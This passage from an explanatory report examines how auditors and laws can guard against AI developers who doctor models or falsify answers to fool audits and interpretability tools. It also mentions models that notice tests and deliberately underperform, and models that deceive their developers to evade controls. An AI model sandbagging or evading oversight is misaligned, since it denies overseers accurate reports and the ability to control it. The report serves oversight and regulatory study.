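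The difference may still have an innocent explanation. The company may send some users to a different model, change its filters, adjust answers to each person or use different settings at different times of day. The auditor has to ask what changed before concluding that the company swapped the model. She should also send the prompts through an ordinary customer account so that the company can't recognise them.

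Checking that the tested model matches the released one would have exposed Meta's use of different versions of Llama 4 Maverick for the leaderboard and the public. But it wouldn't catch a company that sells the same doctored model it submits for audit.

### Hiding the test questions

A company can also falsify its answers to the auditor's questions while leaving the product alone. In the fairness audit described earlier, with 200 queries from each of two groups and a gap one percentage point above the limit, two false answers are enough to pass. The auditor can include check questions whose true answers she already knows. But by the detection formula given earlier, 20 perfectly disguised checks catch a company that falsifies two of 400 answers only 9.5% of the time. If it had to falsify 40, she would catch it 87.8% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore designed a protocol in 2026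 that makes passing require more false answers. They call it oblivious because the company never learns which questions count. With 2,000 loan applications, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the 2,000 applications as a pool of possible questions.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It gives the auditor a short cryptographic fingerprint of the stored answers, so it can't change them later without her noticing.
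3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random and retrieves those answers without revealing which ones she chose.
4. She calculates the gap between the groups and passes or fails the company.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a technique for fetching one entry from a database without the owner learning which. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. She encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the company. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results without decrypting anything. The auditor decrypts the total, which is 1. Because the list is encrypted and the calculation uses every entry, the company can't tell which one she wanted. In Godinot and colleagues' tests, retrieval took about a millisecond from a small database and under four seconds from an eight-gibibyte one.

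The larger pool doesn't by itself make cheating easier to catch. One false answer now moves the gap in the pool by a tenth of a percentage point, so the company needs ten of them to bring the gap down to the limit. But ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the auditor's checks would catch the company equally often.

The auditor's random choice of applications provides the protection. The 400 chosen applications may show a larger gap than the pool does, so a company whose gap in the pool is exactly at the limit would fail about half the time and has to cut the gap further to be reasonably sure of passing. Suppose the limit is ten percentage points and the model approves about half of all applicants. The gap in the sample would typically differ from the gap in the pool by about 4.5 points, so for a 95% chance of passing, the company would have to reduce the gap in the pool to about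 2.6 points. That takes about 84 false answers. With 20 checks, the auditor would then catch the company about 58% of the time instead of 9.5%.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for real datasets, assuming a company wants to hide half its gap and accepts an 80% chance of passing. The table uses 50 checks.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, oblivious audit |
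|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Rearrest predictions, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. They come from a formula that gives a sufficient number of false answers rather than the minimum, and here they assume that the company erases its whole gap. By the same rough method as in the loan example, a company could reach an 80% chance of passing the rearrest audit with about 94 false answers instead of 156. The auditor would then catch it about 75% of the time, only slightly better than in the ordinary audit. The margin the company needs also shrinks as the auditor's sample grows, so the protocol adds most when she can ask only a few questions.

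In the hate speech data, the smaller group is only 8% of the pool, so a few false answers are enough to change its rate. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors sample the groups more evenly.

The company also knows every question in the pool, so it can still prepare good answers to all of them, and passing then shows little about other questions. The retrieval step could also work with activations, so a company could in principle store those for the pool too, but they would be doctored if the model was.

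### Proofs and sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The company first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then attaches a proof to each result, so anyone can check that the result came from those weights.

*ExpProof* applies this to LIME. A refused loan applicant would receive the decision, an explanation and a proof that the bank calculated both with the model it had committed to. The bank then can't use a different model for explanations or quietly change LIME's settings. Yadav and colleagues needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for standard LIME and about 0.12 seconds to check it. But their neural networks had only two layers of 16 units.

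Larger models take far longer. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving that a 13-billion-parameter language model processed one text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes close to 15 minutes. This is partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value, not just the final answer. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That would be roughly twenty times faster per token on a larger model, but the claim comes from a blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

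Audits can tolerate longer delays than a chat service can. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof for a language model into separate proofs for each layer, and is meant for audits, record-keeping and other uses that can wait minutes for a result. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. A proof for one 512-token text took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof covers only some of the model's operations. At that rate, an audit with 5,000 such texts would take about 7.6 days on one processor.

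A proof shows that a calculation was done correctly, but its result may still be misleading. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a company from training a model to give innocent explanations for biased decisions. Similarly, a proof for feature visualization could show that the penguin picture came from running the standard procedure on the committed weights, and the auditor would still be wrong about the rifle feature.

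Trusted hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't access, and it can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the company load its model into such an area and the auditor load her test program and questions, without either seeing the other's secrets. The hardware signs the results, which go into a public registry, and customers can later check that they are using the audited model. The paper's prototype ran standard tests on Llama-3.1, an openly available model.

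This design suits interpretability audits well because the auditor's program could include probes or sparse autoencoders. The company couldn't watch her work or falsify the activations, and she would never hold a copy of the weights. She would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the sealed area instead. Brundage and colleagues mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

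### Training records

Training records are the most direct protection against a doctored model, because an auditor can look for the training that doctored it. A developer that used Gradient Slingshots would have retrained the network with an unusual penalty, and complete records would include that run.

The auditor can check the records by replaying parts of the training. If the company saved the model at regular intervals, she can start from one saved version, repeat the recorded steps and see whether she reaches the next. If the company falsified ten of 1,000 intervals and she replays 50 at random, she has about a 40% chance of including a false one. If it falsified only one, her chance is 5%. She should therefore always replay the last few intervals, where a company would most naturally make a final change to the model. Differences between processors can also change the result slightly,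 so she has to decide how closely the versions must match.

A cryptographic proof of every training step would avoid this guesswork, but the proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times longer than the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps would take 14 to 29 days on one processor.

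The records help only if they are complete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to account for a company's computing power, so that a hidden training run would show up as unexplained use. This works best for large runs. Doctoring the weapon detector took very little data, and a similar run inside a large company could easily go unnoticed among ordinary experiments.

### What audits cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", what audits at each level might cost. They estimated in January 2026 when each level could be ready, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments began soon afterwards.

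| Level | Estimated cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months, similar to the length of an AAL-2 audit. But AAL-2 also expects auditors to interview staff from several parts of the company, and OpenAI decides whom Apollo may meet.

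The upper levels cost more because auditors check the evidence as well as the model. At AAL-4, several teams that share no tools or suppliers would work separately, inspectors would arrive without warning, and technicians would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Automation might lower costs, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

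The largest developers can afford these sums. Several million dollars is small next to the average of at least $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in embedded evaluation. But for a startup that earns $5 million a year from a hospital assistant, an AAL-2 audit would take at least a fifth of its revenue. Requiring one from every developer could drive small companies, including honest ones, out of the market.

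Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't make feature visualization reliable. Auditors might find the training run that doctored a network in the tamper-evident logs, but visualizations of that network would still be false. Much of the extra money goes toward making certain that records and machines can be trusted, which only indirectly helps auditors interpret the model's internals.

### Weights, trade secrets and scarce auditors

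Interpretability audits often need access to a model's weights, which are a company's most valuable secret. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that protect the public product, and each copy an auditor holds is another that could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several competitors could also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

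Companies can reduce these risks without refusing access by requiring auditors to work on site, or by dividing the sensitive material so that no auditor sees all of it. Both measures can weaken the audit, because the company can watch an on-site auditor work, and an auditor who sees only part of the material may miss a deception that is visible only in the whole. Trusted hardware avoids some of these problems, but nobody has yet shown that it works for an audit of a leading model.

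Audit designs that reveal less about a model also tend to detect fewer kinds of problems. In the oblivious protocol, the auditor learns 400 answers and nothing else about the model. That suits a lender whose fairness is in question, but it wouldn't help anyone find a hidden objective.

Suitable auditors are scarce too. A thorough audit can require experts in interpretability, computer security and biological weapons, and the companies that build the models compete for the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers, who have many of the right skills, although some would later want jobs at the companies they had audited. Having a second team repeat the work makes the shortage worse.

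Auditors also face legal risks out of proportion to their fees. If a critical report lowers a company's share price, the company may sue, and the legal costs might bankrupt a small audit firm even if it wins. Such a firm could reasonably refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which need auditing most. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn that careless drafting could leave nobody liable when a model causes harm.

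### False accusations

An audit that looks for deception will sometimes find it where there is none. Nobody seems to have published how often interpretability audits would make this mistake, but even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 developers doctor their models, and a test catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest developers, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 flagged developers, about 15%, would have doctored their models.

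Honest companies can look suspicious for many reasons. The product may differ from the audited copy because of a routine update, and replayed training may not match the original run exactly. In interpretability, the most useful sign of doctoring is a mismatch between the synthetic image generated to show what a unit responds to and the photographs that activate it. But Geirhos and colleagues found that an ordinary network processes synthetic images quite differently from photographs in most of its layers, so an auditor needs to know how much mismatch is normal before accusing anyone.

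An honest company can also fail an audit by chance, even when nobody suspects fraud. If a lender's true fairness gap is eight percentage points and the limit is ten, the measured gap in a random sample of 200 applicants from each group will exceed the limit about a third of the time. With 2,000 from each group, it will do so about a tenth of the time. Running more queries would be a cheap way to protect such lenders.

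Auditors can limit the harm by treating a flag as a reason to investigate. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusion. This takes time, and it may let a dishonest company learn how the auditor caught it. But in the example above, an auditor who published every flag would accuse more than five honest companies for each dishonest one, and companies would have good reason to resist such audits.

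### If only resistant tools counted

A regulator might accept evidence only from manipulation-resistant tools, whose results a developer can't change without being noticed or changing the fact being measured. Perhaps none of today's main interpretability tools would qualify. Researchers have made feature visualization, LIME, SHAP and circuit diagrams give false results, and developers can train language models so that probes miss a behaviour that is still there.

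Companies can manipulate output tests too, as Meta did when it cleaned up the adverts that Japanese regulators were searching for. But better testing conditions can often fix this. If the auditor sends secret questions to the real product through an ordinary account, the company can't change the results without changing how the product treats its customers. Better conditions don't fix interpretability tools in the same way, because the deception is in the model itself. A strict rule would therefore burden interpretability more than other kinds of testing.

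How much an audit would lose without interpretability tools is uncertain. In the auditing game with a hidden objective, only the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but in *AuditBench*, the AI agent did best with tools that used only the model's answers. Auditors would mainly lose the chance to find problems they didn't think to test for.

Auditors can keep most of their chance of finding problems with tools that a developer might manipulate by using them for leads and not counting a clean result as assurance. Suppose a sparse autoencoder applied to a hospital's AI assistant has a feature that seems to represent guessing, and it is active when the assistant gives doses of rare drugs. The auditor asks the assistant for 500 such doses and checks the answers against a reference book. If 60 are wrong, that finding holds even if she misnamed the feature or the tool can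 be manipulated. If the autoencoder turns up nothing, she reports only the results of her other tests. A dishonest developer could still hide leads or waste her time with false ones, but it couldn't use the tool to obtain a clean report.

This approach can't show that a model has no hidden behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger, because neither output tests nor a tool that supplies only leads can rule it out. This is what some buyers most want to know, but an auditor who follows the rule would have to tell them that the question is open, even after a long and expensive audit.

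Geirhos and colleagues suggest changing the networks instead, by building in a structure that makes visualizations more reliable. The simplest reliable structure is a scoring formula rather than a neural network. A lender might score applicants by adding 10 points for each year of credit history and subtracting 30 for each missed payment. An auditor who reads those two numbers knows exactly how the model works, and the lender can't change them without changing the decisions. She would still have to check that the lender uses this model for its customers, and that a harmless-looking input such as a postcode isn't standing in for race.

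Nobody knows how to extend this to a language model without making the model much less useful. Geirhos and colleagues' proofs show how tight the restrictions may have to be, since the only functions they found to be always reliable were constants and straight lines in a single number. Yadav and colleagues suggest also designing explanation methods that are hard to manipulate and take little computation to prove. Either route could take years. A developer with a successful ordinary model has little reason to replace it with a weaker one that is easier to audit, unless its customers or regulators insist.

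## What current law assumes about the developer

The main AI laws of late 2026 don't appear to require regulators to reject evidence that a developer could manipulate. Most of them rely on what the developer writes about its own models, and punish the developer if somebody shows that it lied. The answers to the five questions about an audit regime depend mostly on whether a public authority or the developer hires the examiner.

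### The European Commission's own evaluations

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest of these cover models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises their developers.

The Office normally begins with documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation the act requires developers to write, and any further information it needs to check compliance. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains "fully responsible" if the answer is misleading. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, since the Office can't judge compliance without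 reliable information about what a model can do.

The Office may also examine a model directly, on either of two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may check compliance, but only where the information it has requested is "insufficient". It may also investigate systemic risk, without having to find any gap in the documents. If a company's documents were false but looked complete, they would not seem insufficient, and the Office could examine the model only on the ground of systemic risk, which covers only the most capable models.

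The detailed rules for these examinations took effect in August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during use. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's employees have, which is more than OpenAI's assessors have obtained by agreement. An examiner with these rights could run her own probes and sparse autoencoders, and switch off parts of the model to see what changes.

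The Commission may also order the company to disable logging of the examination, to the extent needed to keep it confidential. This makes the company much less likely to learn the tests, a risk that OpenAI's agreements did not solve.

The Commission, not the developer, chooses the examiner. It can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, and it considers whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, or has held a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. But the people with the most experience of examining leading models got it by working with the companies that build them. Apollo Research and Transluce both have agreements with OpenAI, so the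 Commission may have to choose between an experienced examiner and an independent one.

A company that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission has to show only that the company acted "intentionally or negligently", so it doesn't have to prove deliberate deception, which Zweers and colleagues expect to be very hard with AI systems. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on misleading information.

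It is less clear whether these fines cover a doctored model. Suppose a developer doctors an image model the way researchers doctored the weapon detector, then sells that version and gives the Commission the same one. The developer has provided access to the right model, and nobody has made a false statement about it. The Commission could argue that the developer's documents were incomplete because they omitted the retraining, or that the developer failed in its duty to assess the model's risks. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they are untested because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026.

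### The Code of Practice

Most outside testing in Europe will probably happen under a voluntary code. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, or show it another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

Signatories to the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) agree to have independent outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk. A company can skip the outside test only if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

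The company selects the evaluators, who must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on it. The code doesn't define how much paid work creates financial dependence. Losing one developer's business would hurt a ten-person firm that earns most of its income from that developer much more than it would hurt a large consulting firm.

Evaluators get access to activations, gradients and the model's written reasoning "as appropriate", and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission, but evaluators working on the company's machines can't easily check whether the company does so.

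The code also protects outsiders who test a model after its release. The company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The code plans for adversaries but rarely treats the developer as one. It defines deception as something a model does, such as noticing a test and deliberately performing badly. It calls for safeguards that withstand "adversarial pressure", meaning attempts by users to get round them. It lists "senior management" among possible insider threats, but the company is responsible for the security measures against those threats, so a chief executive who wanted to mislead an evaluator would be in charge of the people meant to stop him.

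### Assessors who see the model last

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or help employers choose between job applicants. Most developers of such systems may assess their own compliance, but some need approval from a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has designated.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a developer applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't applied to another one at the same time. The notified body reads the documentation and may get full access to the training and testing data. It can ask for more evidence, and if it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it has to run adequate ones itself. It may see the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and "all other reasonable means" of checking have proved insufficient.

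Similarly, national authorities that supervise products on the market can obtain source code only if they need it to assess the system and if checks based on the developer's own data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient", according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

Under these rules, an interpretability audit that needs access to the model's internals is a last resort. Starting with documents works well when developers are honest, because reading documents takes less work than examining weights and a careless company's documents often reveal its mistakes. But a deceptive company could select test photographs on which its face-recognition system does well and write a consistent account of them, and the assessor might then never have a reason to ask for the model. Similarly, in the 1896 cotton mill case, English judges required auditors to look harder only once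 something seemed suspicious.

An assessor who becomes suspicious can investigate well without examining the model's internals. She could test the face-recognition system on her own photographs and count the errors for each group of people, which would expose this deception more reliably than a feature visualization. Annex VII also gives her access to the premises where the developer builds and tests the system, and requires her to audit the company periodically afterwards.

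Developers who mislead a notified body or a national authority risk fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. They don't yet face assessments by these bodies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

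The same amending law gave the AI Office stronger powers over some systems, mainly those built on the developer's own general-purpose model, such as a company's chatbot that runs on its own language model. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. They can also order a company to keep data and documents, and can appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to comply can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it refuses.

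Officials may also demand "explanations relating to" an AI system. A company can choose a flattering method when it writes such an explanation, as the bank described by Bordt and colleagues could. But the Office can order access to the system and check the explanation. The right to enter premises is less useful against developers whose main offices are in the United States.

### Audits of online platforms

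The EU already required outside audits before the AI Act. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet their legal duties. Cooley (2026) describes the new Illinois law on AI audits as part of the same trend.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. However, an auditor can still attract customers by being known as lenient, which was one of the problems Duflo and colleagues tried to fix in Gujarat.

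The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. It must also refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This wording covers conduct as well as statements. If a platform deleted scam adverts only where its auditor was about to search, as Meta did with the Japanese regulators' searches, it would arguably undermine the audit even if it answered every question truthfully. Doctoring a model to mislead an interpretability tool is the same sort of conduct, so a ban on undermining an examination would fit it better than a ban on false information.

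### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Annual audits become mandatory on 1 January 2028.

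According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the developer hires the auditor, who can't have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days the public gets a summary and a redacted report, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security protocols. Those protocols may well include logging the auditor's work.

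The law restricts what the auditor examines more than what she can access. Large developers have to write and publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the auditor checks whether the company complies with it. If the framework says that staff will use a probe to look for deception before every release, the auditor can confirm that they did so without asking whether the model had learned to evade the probe. A company with a vague framework will also pass more easily than one that made demanding promises.

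The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them. A company that withheld necessary materials from its auditor would presumably be in violation. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit requirement covers. If a clean report were worth $50 million to such a company, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it from withholding materials even if it were certain to be caught, although lawsuits and lost customers might.

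California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's, but without the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that Illinois adopted and extended. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess its risks. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

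SB 53 forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a company may still be liable for a careless one. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because the state has no auditor inside the company. As in the European code, the only deceiver the law describes in detail is the model. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

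Two other California bills from 2025 approached auditing differently, and neither became law that year. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given developers more reason to manipulate an audit. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would have done little about developers who deceive honest auditors.

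In July 2026 DLA Piper still counted the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. Members of Congress from both parties have circulated a draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and supervise the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. The proposed federal system resembles the oversight of financial auditors, though developers would still hire their own auditors. If Congress passes the draft, companies might not need two audits, because Illinois can accept compliance with an equivalent federal requirement instead of its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

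### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

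The accord therefore depends more on the companies' honesty than any of the laws do. A court could not enforce the accord against a company that misled its auditor. If the company then advertised the audit, it might still break American consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive claims, or securities law, which forbids misleading investors. But the Federal Trade Commission or a shareholder would first have to discover the deception.

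### The answers side by side

| Regime | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner may see | Can the developer learn the tests? | What the developer's statements are worth | Penalty for misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: Commission evaluations | The Commission | Anything up to weights and employee-level access | The Commission can order logging off | A starting point that the Commission can check | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
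| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Activations and gradients, as appropriate | The developer promises not to store or analyse test runs | Evidence alongside outside tests | No separate fine, but the Commission considers the code when it fines under the act |
| AI Act: notified bodies | The developer | Documents and data first, the model last | It designs and runs the first tests itself | The main evidence, unless doubts arise | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
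| Digital Services Act audits | The platform | All relevant data and premises | Possibly, but it may not undermine the audit | Evidence for the auditor to test | Up to 6% of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All necessary materials | Possibly, through its security protocols | Its own framework sets the standard | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the contract | The main evidence | Up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
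| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | Depends on the contract | Depends on the auditor | None in the accord |

The common reading that these laws presume honesty and punish lies afterwards fits California, New York and the notified bodies well. It fits the Commission's evaluations much less well, because the Commission can choose its own examiners, work unobserved and look inside the model. These powers come close to an audit designed against a dishonest developer, but the Commission has to decide to use them, and may never do so for most models. The Digital Services Act and Illinois are in between, because they require someone to check the company's account but let the company pick that person.

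### Interpretability and manipulation in the legal texts

None of these regimes requires examiners to use interpretability tools. The Code of Practice comes closest, since its signatories offer evaluators the activations and gradients that such tools need. But the code's examples of evaluation methods are of other kinds, such as question sets, benchmarks and simulated attacks. Its standards for sound testing do mention techniques that make a model more transparent, such as written reasoning that reflects the model's "inner workings". The AI Act also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. That requirement is about helping customers use the system, and a developer could meet it with an explanation that would fail an adversarial audit.

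Legislators may have been wise not to name specific tools. If a 2019 law had required feature visualization, which looked promising then, companies would now have to produce evidence that auditors shouldn't trust.

The laws also lack a general requirement that evidence resist manipulation by the developer, though they contain parts of one. The Commission can switch off logging, and signatories to the code promise not to train their models on evaluators' test runs, but neither measure helps if the company has already doctored the model. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand tampering by "unauthorised third parties", which does not cover a developer altering its own model.

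### Why the law checks documents first

There are good practical reasons for this arrangement. Regulators supervise many more systems than they could examine directly, and most faults are probably accidents that an honest company will describe if asked the right question. Requiring truthful answers and punishing false ones takes few resources. Rules that begin with documents also protect trade secrets and give companies some protection against unjustified searches of their systems.

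The Commission's power to examine models can deter developers even if it rarely uses that power, since a developer that can't predict the next examination faces something like the random searches in the inspection game. For this to work, the Commission would have to examine some models that nobody suspects. If it waits for a scientific alert or a visible gap in the documents, a developer that hides a fault well can expect to avoid examination.

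The strongest objection is that when no tool can detect a manipulation, even a €600 million fine won't deter a developer that has no chance of getting caught, and negligence rules help only once someone has found the deception. Defenders can answer that an adversarial audit would miss the manipulation too. That is true of the audit's tools, but an investigator might still find the training run that doctored the model or an engineer who worked on it. The laws differ a great deal in whether anyone would investigate.

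A trick that fools today's tools may not fool later ones. Under its July rules, the Commission can fine a company up to five years after an offence, or after the end of a continuing offence. Each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years. Suppose a company sells a doctored model for two years, this counts as a continuing offence, and better tools give a 5% chance each year of exposing it. Over the seven years in which the Commission could act, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With a fine of €600 million, the expected cost of cheating is about €180 million, compared with €30 million if discovery were possible only in the first year.

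A later examiner can run a better tool on a model only if a copy of it still exists. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to keep certain documentation for at least ten years, including descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards. That list doesn't include the weights, which the examiner would need. The AI Office can order companies to retain data for the systems it supervises directly, and an order covering the weights of every audited version would cost a large developer little more than storage.
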